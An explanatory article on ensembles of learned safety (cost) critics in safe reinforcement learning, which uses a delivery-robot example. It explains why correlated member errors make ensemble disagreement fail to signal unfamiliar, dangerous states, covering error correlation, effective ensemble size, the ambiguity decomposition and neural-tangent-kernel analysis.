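# Correlated errors and lost diversity in ensembles of learned safety critics

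## What is a safety critic, and why train several?

A safety critic (many papers write "cost critic") is a learned function that estimates how much harm will follow if a machine takes a particular action in a particular situation. Safety critics are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The critic is usually a neural network, and it returns a single number. That number does not show how much experience it is based on, so a prediction based on ten thousand similar situations looks the same as a guess about a situation unlike anything in the training data. Designers therefore often train an ensemble of several critics, called members, for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning that the situation is unfamiliar. However, members with the same training experience can give no warning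 because they agree with one another even when they are all wrong.

### Reward, cost and a limit

At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, s, and chooses an action, a, using a rule called its policy. It then receives a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries only to collect as much reward as possible over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, c, which is positive when something harmful happens and usually zero otherwise. The agent must then collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit, d. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process.

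Suppose a robot delivers parcels along the corridors of an office building. It earns a reward for each delivery and incurs a cost of 1 if it hits something, which also ends the run. Its sensors give its speed, its distance from nearby objects and a camera image of the floor ahead. It was trained only on dry floors, where it can stop from full speed in less than a metre. Now it turns a corner onto a freshly mopped floor with a trolley two metres ahead. It will slide much further on this floor than on any it was trained on.

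The quantity that a safety critic has to learn is the cost value, Q_c(s, a). This is the total cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q_c(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

E is the average over possible futures, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. The robot's run ends at its first collision, so its cost value is close to the probability that it will hit something. If γ were 1, the value would be exactly that probability, as *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) points out. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) likewise defines its safety critic as an estimate of the probability of future failure. The limit d divides every state-action pair into safe (Q_c at or below d) and unsafe (Q_c above d), as in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained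 Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026).

### Learning from the next step's estimate

A critic learns from transitions. A transition is one recorded step of experience: the state, the action, the cost and the next state, s′. The agent could wait until each run ended and add up the costs, but most critics use a shortcut called bootstrapping, in which the critic's own estimate for the next state stands in for the rest of the run. The value the critic trains towards is the bootstrapped target:

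y = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the policy would choose in s′. Training adjusts the network's weights to move Q_c(s, a) towards y, usually by reducing the squared difference between them. Suppose the robot's critic predicts 0.02 for rolling forward at a certain distance from the trolley. The step has a cost of 0, and the critic predicts 0.04 for the next state. With γ at 0.99, the target is about 0.04, so the prediction of 0.02 should rise. For a step that ends in a collision, the target is 1. Over many updates, the cost of the collision spreads back to earlier states, so the critic learns to predict collisions several steps ahead. Errors spread the same way, because a wrong estimate for s′ becomes part of the target for s.

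Some safety critics are trained without bootstrapping. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label each recorded state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether a failure followed within a fixed number of steps, then train the critic to predict that label. A window of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best.

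Bootstrapping has an awkward side. The network under training also produces its own target, so every adjustment shifts the value it is adjusting towards. This feedback can make errors reinforce themselves until training diverges, according to Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*. The usual cure is a target network, a lagged copy of the critic that serves only to compute Q_c(s′, a′). *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) traces two ways of keeping the copy up to date. The deep Q-network (DQN), an early deep reinforcement learning method, replaced the copy with the current weights at intervals. DDPG, a method for continuous control, moved the copy a little at every step:

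target weights ← τ × current weights + (1 − τ) × target weights

With τ at 0.01, the copy closes one hundredth of the gap at each update. The speed is a compromise, because a target that changes at every step may make learning unstable, while a fixed one prevents progress, as explained in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Pleiss and colleagues note that several recent methods don't use target networks, but that the lagged copy remains the default.

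### What designers do with the estimate

The simplest use of a safety critic is to block risky actions. Srinivasan and colleagues set an action's probability to zero if its predicted risk of failure exceeds a threshold, and the agent chooses among the rest. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead train a task policy to pursue the reward and a recovery policy to lower the critic's risk estimate. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy takes control for that step.

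*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer version. The agent has a cost budget for each run and tracks how much remains. An action keeps its usual weight if its predicted cost fits within the remaining budget. If the predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget by x, the agent multiplies the action's weight by e⁻ˣ, so an overshoot of 1 leaves about 37% of the weight and an overshoot of 3 leaves about 5%.

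The critic can also shape the policy during training. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a standard objective in which the policy maximizes

Q_r − λ(Q_c − d)

where Q_r is the expected total reward and λ is a penalty weight. The training procedure raises λ while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it, to zero at the least, while the estimate is below.

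All of these uses compare the predicted cost with an absolute number, so errors in cost are more serious than errors in reward. Wu and colleagues observe that a reward estimate only has to rank the actions correctly. An agent still picks the best action if its reward critic overrates every action by 100. But if the robot's cost critic underrates every action by 0.02, an action with a true cost of 0.06 gets a predicted cost of 0.04, which falls within a limit of 0.05. The penalty weight λ is just as sensitive, because its ideal value in the objective above is infinite when the cost is over the limit and zero when it is not. A small error near the limit can therefore push training in the wrong direction.

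Learning also tends to make a critic underestimate cost, which is the dangerous direction. Suppose the robot can either brake or swerve, both actions have a true cost of 0.06, and each estimate is independently 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 0.04 three times out of four and averages 0.05. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate therefore tends to underestimate its cost, and bootstrapping passes the underestimate on to earlier states. Wu and colleagues found this bias when they compared a critic's predictions with costs averaged over 100 test runs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports it in two other established methods, using averages over 1,000 runs.

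Overestimating costs does less damage to safety than underestimating them. An agent avoids actions with high predicted costs, so overestimates spread little from one state to another, whereas an underestimate draws the agent towards states where the critic is wrong. Too much caution does hurt performance, since a delivery robot that overrates every risk will deliver few parcels. Still, most designers prefer overestimates to underestimates, and an ensemble offers a way to raise the critic's estimates selectively.

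### Several critics in place of one

The standard ensemble is easy to build. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics with the same architecture on the same data, and the members differ only in their random initial weights. Four members were enough for simulated walking and running, and they used six for navigation among obstacles. Each member has its own target network, so it learns from its own estimate of future cost from the next state.

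The members' predictions then have to become one number. The plainest rule is to take their mean, which smooths out individual errors but does nothing to favour caution. Kwon and colleagues take the maximum of four members, so that one member's underestimate cannot make an action look safe by itself. Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound:

cautious estimate = mean + k × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the members' predictions for one state and action, and k sets how much caution a given spread adds. Their final method uses a k of 0.5 on nearly every task. The table applies these rules to the robot, first with four members that disagree (predictions of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.08) and then with four that all predict 0.04.

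| Rule | Members disagree | Members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Mean + 0.5 × spread | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Maximum | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| Mean + 2 × spread | 0.087 | 0.040 |

With a limit of 0.05, the mean allows the action in both cases. The other rules block it when the members disagree, but when the members agree, every rule returns 0.04, whatever the true cost is. Adding a member can never lower the maximum, so how conservative this rule is depends on the size of the ensemble. Ju and colleagues use a rule that gives more weight to the members with the highest cost estimates, so its result falls between the mean and the maximum.

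### Disagreement as a sign of missing data

All the cautious rules rely on the assumption that members disagree where data are missing. Wu and colleagues make this assumption when they use the spread to measure uncertainty caused by too little data. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), on autonomous driving, makes it about an ensemble that predicts what a car will observe next, whose members are said to converge in well-visited regions and disagree where data are sparse. The intuition is that training pushes every member towards the same answer wherever there are transitions to learn from. Elsewhere nothing does, so their different starting weights should leave them with different guesses. The robot's critics would then disagree on the mopped floor, the upper confidence bound would rise above the limit, and the robot would slow down.

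The robot's ignorance of wet floors is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data and would shrink with more of it. Other uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as whether somebody steps out of a doorway, and more data would not remove it. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a safety filter that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty may let unsafe situations through or become needlessly restrictive.

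A safety method can depend heavily on this assumption. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of dynamics models, which predict the next state, whereas a safety critic would predict cost. Its filter keeps the agent away from both failures and regions where the ensemble is uncertain, and it opens up the uncertain regions as new data arrive. If the members were confidently wrong about a region, the filter would treat it as familiar.

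There is some evidence that the spread responds to unfamiliar conditions. Ju and colleagues trained their critics on flat ground and tested them on uneven terrain with stronger pushes. The spread increased in situations unlike the training data, and in the run they show, it peaked when predicted safety dropped sharply.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested a direct counterpart to the wet floor and got a different result. They trained three dynamics models on a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block, then made the floor slippery partway through a run. The error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics,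 raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak argue that the usual assumption has two steps. The first is that the spread is wide where training data were thin. The second, which authors seldom state, is that something new in the world shows up as something new in the models' input. In their experiment, the slipperiness was detectable from how the block moved across successive images, but the models had learned to ignore how the block responded to a push. The result shows that an ensemble can miss the kind of change that the delivery robot meets, but it does not settle how safety critics behave, because it comes from a single simulated task and the models predict motion, not cost.

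If the robot's camera image shows no trace of the water, the wet corridor and a dry one are the same input. Every member then makes the prediction it would make for a dry floor, and no training method could make the members disagree about one corridor but not the other. If the image does show the water, the input is new to every member. Their different starting weights can then lead to different predictions, but nothing in the training procedure requires the predictions to differ.

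## What does an ensemble lose when its members err together?

When an ensemble's members make the same mistake, averaging their outputs no longer reduces the error, and the spread of those outputs no longer reveals it. Both losses depend on the error correlation ρ, which measures how far members err in the same direction on the same input. If ρ is 0, one member's error does not help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, all members are wrong by the same amount.

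### A shared part and a private part

Suppose the robot meets many unfamiliar floors, such as wet tiles, fresh polish and a steep ramp. On each floor, member m's error e_m is its prediction minus the true cost, so a negative error means that the member underestimates the danger. Assume that each member's errors average zero over all these floors and have variance σ², and that every pair of members has the same correlation ρ, which is not negative. Each error then splits into two parts:

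e_m = c + u_m

The shared part c is the same for every member and has variance ρσ². The private part u_m is independent from member to member and has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging M members leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the private part by M:

variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M = σ²(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl, 2020) uses this formula to explain why averaging several agents' value estimates can help. The variance of the average falls to σ²/M when errors are independent and stays at σ² when they are perfectly correlated.

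The spread depends only on differences between members. Subtract one member's prediction from another's, and both the true cost and c drop out, leaving the difference between two private parts. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), on language models that read company filings, states the same result as a lemma: agreement is "blind to the common component". Each private part differs from the average private part by an amount with variance (1 − ρ)σ²(1 − 1/M), so the M squared differences add up to (M − 1)(1 − ρ)σ² on average. Dividing by M − 1, the usual convention for a sample, gives

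expected squared spread = σ²(1 − ρ)

Some authors divide by M, which multiplies the result by (M − 1)/M. The earlier figures for the robot's four-member ensemble used that version.

As the correlation ρ between the critics' errors rises, the error of their mean grows and their spread shrinks. The spread also doesn't reveal a shared bias. If every critic underestimates cost by β on average, the mean's expected squared error increases by β² while the spread stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that cost critics do tend to underestimate.

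No method of combining the members' predictions can reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for ensembles of AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If you add any amount to the true value and subtract it from every member's error, the predictions stay the same. For example, five critics could all predict a collision risk near 25% whether the true risk is 25% or 45%. Only outside evidence about the true risk can distinguish the two cases.

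Comparing five predictions with the outcome of a single run of the robot inflates the estimate of ρ. The run either ends in a collision or does not, and the random noise in that one outcome enters all five errors, where it looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab address this by measuring the truth twice, independently, and calculating the covariance between the two resulting sets of errors, in which the noise averages out.

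### Five critics on unfamiliar floors

Suppose an ensemble has five critics, and each one's error in estimating collision risk has a standard deviation σ of 10 percentage points. If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the spread among the critics is about 10 points and the standard deviation of the mean's error is 10/√5, or about 4.5. If ρ is 0.9, the spread falls to √(100 × 0.1), or about 3.2, while the standard deviation of the mean's error rises to √(100 × 4.6/5), or about 9.6. Each critic is as accurate as before, but the spread has fallen from about twice the mean's typical error to about a third of it.

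If the robot uses a cautious upper confidence bound, the mean plus two spreads, the bound is too low whenever the mean underestimates the risk by more than two spreads. For this calculation, the spread is fixed at the values above and the errors are normally distributed. With independent errors, the bound is too low only if the mean is more than 20 points too low, which is about 4.5 standard deviations and happens about four times in a million. At a ρ of 0.9, the mean only has to be 6.3 points too low, which is about two thirds of a standard deviation and happens about 25% of the time.

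| Members | ρ | Spread | Mean's error | Chance that mean + 2 spreads is too low | Chance that the maximum is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 0.0004% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 25% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 25% | 23% |

In practice, the spread of five members varies a good deal from floor to floor. Allowing for this raises the bound's chance of failure to about 0.6% with independent errors and 27% at a ρ of 0.9. Independent critics therefore fail more often than four times in a million, but correlated critics still fail almost fifty times as often as independent ones.

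A larger multiple of the spread would help if the designer knew how large to make it. For the bound to be too low only 2.5% of the time, the multiple must be about 0.9 when ρ is 0 and about 5.9 when ρ is 0.9. The designer can tune the multiple on dry floors, where the true costs are known, but ρ may be much higher on wet floors.

In one real case, river forecasting, the right multiple changed. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten networks on flows in Western Canada from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on 2013 to 2022. After a small correction for ensemble size, the error was about twice the spread when the predicted flow was low and more than four times the spread when it was high. On days when the river exceeded its highest level in the training record, the error was 18 times the spread. Measurement error and natural randomness account for part of these gaps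 because the spread includes neither, so the trend is more informative than the absolute figures. Since the error grew faster than the spread, no single multiple could have corrected the spread.

Predictions with a larger spread still usually had larger errors, though ranking them by predicted flow alone did nearly as well. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that disagreement ranked one-step errors fairly well under training conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Such a ranking is useful for choosing which predictions to check first, but it is not enough for comparing a cost with a limit.

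### How many members is an ensemble worth?

The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members whose mean would be as accurate as that of the actual ensemble:

effective size = M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)

At a ρ of 0.9, five members are equivalent to 1.09 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to 1.11. Going from five to fifty reduces the mean's error from 9.6 points to 9.5 and leaves the expected spread unchanged. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many members the designer adds. Lowering ρ helps far more, since five members at a ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, which is more than any number of members can reach at 0.9.

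Correlations near 0.9 can occur in practice. In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks on simulations of liquid silicon, varying only their starting weights. On new samples of the liquid, the average correlation between members' errors was 0.85, which makes the 30 networks equivalent to about 1.2 networks with independent errors. Training on different subsets of the data did not help, and the correlation was 0.88. When the researchers applied the ensemble to solid silicon, the true energies lay outside its uncertainty band in most cases.

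*Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) found that four-member pools of medical imaging models were equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.9 independent members, depending on the task. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

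None of these ensembles consists of safety critics, so the figures show what is possible, not what ρ cost critics will have. The effective size also describes only the accuracy of the mean. Afrin and Shihab note that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all members fail at once.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between disagreement and error. Let Q_m be a member's prediction, Q̄ the mean prediction and q the true cost. For any single input,

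(Q̄ − q)² = average of (Q_m − q)² − average of (Q_m − Q̄)²

To prove this, we write Q_m − q as (Q_m − Q̄) + (Q̄ − q), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The last term in the formula is the ambiguity, which is the squared spread computed with divisor M. It cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that this form of the result applies only to squared error and a plain average, so it does not guarantee the same for the maximum.

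The formula implies that more disagreement reduces the ensemble's error only if the members' average squared error rises by less than the ambiguity does. Suppose that the true cost in the robot example is 0.06. The earlier predictions of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.08 have an average squared error of 0.00095 and an ambiguity of 0.00055, so the squared error of their mean is 0.0004. Four members that all predict 0.04 have an average squared error of 0.0004 and an ambiguity of zero, so the squared error of their mean is also 0.0004.

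The formula holds on both wet and dry floors, but nobody knows the true cost on the wet floor, so the robot can calculate only the ambiguity. The ambiguity is only a lower bound on the average member's squared error. Strong disagreement therefore proves that some members are wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby warned that low ambiguity does not imply low error, and that strongly biased members agree even outside the training set.

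They did find disagreement useful for collecting data. In a small experiment, they added training examples one at a time, each time picking the input with the highest ambiguity from 800 random candidates. The ensemble learned better than one given random examples. But the candidates came from the same range as the test inputs, so the experiment does not show that disagreement rises on new kinds of input.

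### Why the maximum fails too

Taking the maximum of the members' predictions does not remove a shared error either. Every prediction contains the same error c, so the maximum is the true cost plus c plus the largest private part. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses this split in a proof about equally correlated normal variables. If c is −15 points, the maximum is below the true cost unless the largest private part is at least 15 points.

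The maximum of several cost critics is in effect another upper confidence bound. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) studies the opposite case, an agent that takes the minimum of several reward critics. It points out that the expected minimum is roughly the mean minus a multiple of the spread, and that this multiple depends only on the number of critics (about 1.2 for five). By symmetry, the expected maximum of five cost critics is about 12 points above the mean when ρ is 0 and just under 4 points above it when ρ is 0.9.

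The maximum is too low only if every member underestimates the cost. With five members, this happens about 3% of the time if they are independent and about 35% of the time at a ρ of 0.9. Adding members raises the maximum, unlike the mean, but slowly. With fifty members at the same ρ, the maximum is still too low about 23% of the time. An and colleagues needed 500 critics to learn stably on one simulated hopping task, and they traced the need for such large ensembles to critics that responded similarly to changes in the action.

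When the robot picks the action with the lowest predicted risk, it tends to underestimate that action's risk, and shared errors also make this worse. Suppose it uses the critics' mean prediction to choose among ten actions with the same true risk, and errors are independent from one action to the next. With five independent critics, the chosen action's true risk is on average about 7 points higher than predicted. With a ρ of 0.9, the gap is about 15 points. Afrin and Shihab analyse the same effect in systems that pick the highest-scoring of K answers, and prove that the expected gap grows no faster than the square root of log K.

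### Different weights, different predictions, different errors

Researchers use the word "diversity" for several properties of an ensemble, and only one of them protects the robot.

Different weights are the easiest kind of diversity to obtain, since random starting values produce them, but they don't guarantee different predictions. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but none of its predictions, and the 30 silicon networks had different weights but nearly the same errors.

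The spread measures how much the members' predictions differ, but members that differ can still all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose five critics put the risk on the wet floor at 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and the true risk is 45%. The spread is large, at 7.9 points, but even the mean plus two spreads is only about 36%.

Making the members worse can also make their predictions more different. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger networks on images of handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because each was more accurate. Adding random noise to every critic's output would likewise widen the spread without removing any of the shared error. The robot would become more cautious on every floor, including dry ones, and a fixed safety margin could achieve that more easily.

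An ensemble protects the robot when its members make different errors, in the sense of a low ρ. When some members underestimate a risk, others are then about as likely to overestimate it, so the mean is closer to the truth and the spread is large enough to cover the remaining error. Wood and colleagues quote the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who in 2000 called two classifiers diverse if they "make different errors on new data points". "New" matters because members whose errors differ on dry floors may still share an error on a wet floor. A designer can inspect weights and predictions at any time, but measuring errors requires the true cost, which is not recorded for a floor the robot has never crossed.

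## Why do separately trained members agree on states none has seen?

Separately trained critics usually share their data, architecture and training method, and differ only in their random starting weights. Whether they disagree about an unfamiliar state depends on how much those starting weights still affect their predictions there after training. The simplest case to analyse is ordinary regression, in which each critic has its own network and learns from fixed labels instead of bootstrapped targets. Suppose engineers record many of a robot's states and actions on dry floors, label each state-action pair with the total cost that followed, and train five critics on these labels. The robot then reaches a wet floor.

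### A formula for the trained prediction

For very wide networks, theory gives the prediction exactly. Each weight in a wide network has to move only slightly to fit the data, so the output stays close to a linear function of the weights. Training then amounts to kernel regression, a method that predicts at a new input by carrying over what it learned at similar training inputs. The measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel:

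Θ(x, x′) = ∇Q₀(x) · ∇Q₀(x′)

Here Q₀ is the untrained network and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. The kernel is large when a weight change that raises the prediction at x′ also raises it at x. At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training, as Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*.

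Let X be the training inputs and y their labels. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, use the following result to analyse ensembles of value functions:

Q(x) = Q₀(x) + C(y − Q₀(X)) = Q₀(x) − C Q₀(X) + C y

C = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

The term y − Q₀(X) contains the untrained network's errors at the training inputs. Training corrects all of them, and C determines how much of each correction carries over to x. If x is a training input, the prediction becomes the label of x. If x is unlike all the training inputs, C is close to zero and the prediction stays near its random starting value, Q₀(x).

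All members have the same C and labels y, so they differ only in their untrained outputs Q₀. These outputs average zero over random initializations, so the mean prediction of a large ensemble is C y. The spread of the predictions at x is the standard deviation of Q₀(x) − C Q₀(X), which does not contain the labels.

A case with a single training input shows the size of the effect. Suppose that input is a dry floor and the wet floor has similarity c to it, so that C is the number c. Suppose untrained outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 on both floors and a correlation of c between them. The spread on the wet floor is then 0.2 × √(1 − c²), which is 0.17 at a similarity of 0.5, but only 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.99.

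### Similar inputs, different floors

The spread does not depend on the labels, so the engineers could replace every recorded cost with a random number without changing it. For the same reason, it cannot depend on what the labels would have been on the wet floor. Suppose two buildings have floors that look and behave identically when dry, but water makes the tiles slippery in only one of them. Critics trained on the dry floors of either building would have the same mean and the same spread on wet tiles, though only one set of critics would be right.

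The critics' disagreement measures how similar a new input is to the training data, as the network computes similarity. If wet tiles look like dry tiles with a little extra glare, the critics will agree about them. This fits Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor result, in which disagreement did not detect the change in friction. Disagreement may rise only slightly even when the inputs do change. When Khan and Šiljak gave their models unfamiliar sequences of actions, the error in the block's position grew to 2.6 times its normal size within ten steps, while disagreement grew to only 1.2 times.

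Zanger and colleagues give some evidence that the kernel description is useful in practice. They trained a single network to predict an ensemble's spread, using similarities between inputs, instead of labels, as training targets. It recognised unfamiliar kinds of image about as well as real ensembles did, and sometimes better. Their theory assumes a modified ensemble, with a random function added to each member. Networks of ordinary width also follow the formula only roughly, because their kernel changes as they learn. The formula is therefore a guide to which inputs will produce agreement, but it cannot replace a test. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also recommends testing, because an ensemble does not explicitly compare new inputs with those it was trained on.

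### When almost every cost is zero

Safety critics learn from unusually uninformative labels, because a competent robot seldom hits anything and nearly every recorded cost is zero. If all the labels are zero, C y is zero for every input, including the wet floor. The mean then gives no warning, and an upper confidence bound depends entirely on the spread. If the limit is 0.05 and the bound is the mean plus half the spread, the robot blocks an action only when the spread exceeds 0.1. In the example with one training input, that requires a similarity below 0.87.

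Real networks may not keep even that much spread. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ensemble in an environment without rewards may simply learn to predict zero for every state. The same argument applies to costs. If the recorded transitions contain no costs, every member can fit them perfectly by predicting zero everywhere. The consequences are worse than for rewards, because a critic that predicts no cost anywhere approves every action, whereas an agent that predicts no reward anywhere has no reason to explore, which was the problem that concerned Osband and colleagues.

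A few collisions in the data do not help much. Suppose 100 of 100,000 labels are 1 and the rest are 0. Predicting 0 everywhere gives a mean squared error of only 0.001. To do better, the critics have to raise their estimates around the 100 dangerous cases, all of which happened on dry floors.

There is also evidence that networks' predictions move toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed this in image and text networks across eight datasets. The constant was close to the one that would fit the training labels best if the network ignored its input. They traced the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the output depended mostly on the network's bias terms, which do not vary with the input. Exceptions included images altered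 deliberately to fool the network.

For squared error, the best constant prediction is the average label, which is 0.001 in the robot's case. Kang and colleagues did not test cost critics, but if the pattern holds for such critics, all five predictions will approach 0.001 as the floors become less familiar. The spread between the predictions will then shrink, even though it should grow on unfamiliar floors.

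Falling back on the best constant prediction is useful for a classifier, because that constant is the overall frequency of each class, which is suitably uncertain. Kang and colleagues used this by training networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess has an average reward of −3.5, so a network that falls back on the best constant abstains. A cost critic trained on safe driving, however, falls back on predicting little or no cost, which is the least cautious answer it could give.

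### Resampling the data

Designers often try to make members differ by training each one on its own random sample of the transitions, drawn with replacement. This is called bootstrap resampling and is unrelated to bootstrapped targets. Each sample misses about 37% of the transitions. If the data contain only one collision, about two of five critics will not be trained on it, so the critics may disagree about the place where it happened. That disagreement is useful because it shows that the estimate depends on a single event.

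Resampling cannot do the same for wet floors, because no sample contains any. If every label in the data is zero, every label in each sample is zero too. Osband and colleagues point out more generally that bootstrap sampling has no mechanism for uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. Small differences in how the critics fit dry floors can carry over to wet floors, but these differences reflect which dry-floor transitions each critic received by chance.

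Even on familiar floors, resampling changes less than it seems to, because a robot's successive steps are almost identical and a sample that misses one step usually contains its neighbours. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in their *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, which tests networks that predict the energies of atoms and the forces between them. Their resampled ensemble was often overconfident, especially about forces, which they attribute to training on successive snapshots from the same simulations.

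Resampling is often combined with random starting weights, but even together they may not be enough. Khan and Šiljak's three models were trained on resampled data, yet they missed the slippery floor. In their work on the mechanics of materials, *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024) warn that ensembles built this way tend to underestimate uncertainty.

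### Weight decay, architecture and simple rules

Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, can remove the disagreement that random starts provide. Consider a critic with only two weights:

Q = w₁ × speed + w₂ × wetness

On dry floors, wetness is always zero, so w₂ has no effect on the training error and the data never change it. Without weight decay, each member keeps its own random w₂, and the members disagree on wet floors, as designers hope they will. If weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.01% per update, less than 1% of the original w₂ remains in every member after 50,000 updates, and all of them predict almost the same cost for a wet floor as for a dry one.

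The effect is less clear-cut in a deep network, where many sets of weights can fit the data about equally well, but weight decay still pulls every member towards the same point. Osband and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which pulls each member towards a different random function.

A common architecture is another source of agreement, because it determines the kernel and therefore which new inputs count as similar to old ones. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares four methods of fitting a curve, including a Gaussian process (a standard form of kernel regression) and a repulsive ensemble. Methods that performed similarly within the range of the data could give visibly different uncertainty estimates outside it, because the estimates there depended mainly on each method's built-in assumptions. Members with the same architecture share most of these assumptions.

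*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such assumption. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear. Beyond the data, the outermost piece continues in a straight line, whatever the true function does. In one test, the training data were enough for a model that had found the exact rule to determine the answers to 56.3% of distant queries, but ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on those same queries.

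Finally, members can agree because the same simple rule fits everything they have seen. In Khan and Šiljak's training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the disc was pushing it. The current image and the push were therefore almost enough to predict the next image, and training did not require the models to learn how a block slides. Similarly, if stopping distance on dry floors depends only on speed, all five of the robot's critics can ignore the floor. Khan and Šiljak expect training with varied friction to fix this failure, but it still would not require the models to learn about anything else that stayed constant.

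*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately initialised graph networks, which process data made of linked items, gave nearly identical outputs on the datasets tested. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which, for some kinds of shift in the data, models' agreement on unfamiliar data rose in proportion to their agreement on familiar data.

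### Between and beyond the data

The kernel formula implies that critics disagree less in a gap between two groups of data than at an equal distance beyond them. Suppose a bell-shaped measure of similarity gives the point halfway between two training points a similarity of 0.9 to each. If the correlations between untrained outputs follow the same measure, training reduces the spread to 15% of its untrained value at the halfway point, and to 34% at the same distance beyond either training point. A robot trained on carpet and dry tiles may therefore have critics that agree closely about any floor whose image falls between the two, even if that floor is slippery.

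Kurniawan and colleagues tested ensemble predictions beyond the training data. They trained ensembles of 100 networks on data for carbon as diamond, graphite and graphene, using four methods that included random starting weights and resampling. They then stretched and compressed the simulated crystals and compared the predicted energies with reference calculations. For graphite and graphene near their natural size, which resembled the training data, the reference energies lay within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean. For diamond, whose test structures barely overlapped with the training data, most reference energies lay outside that range.

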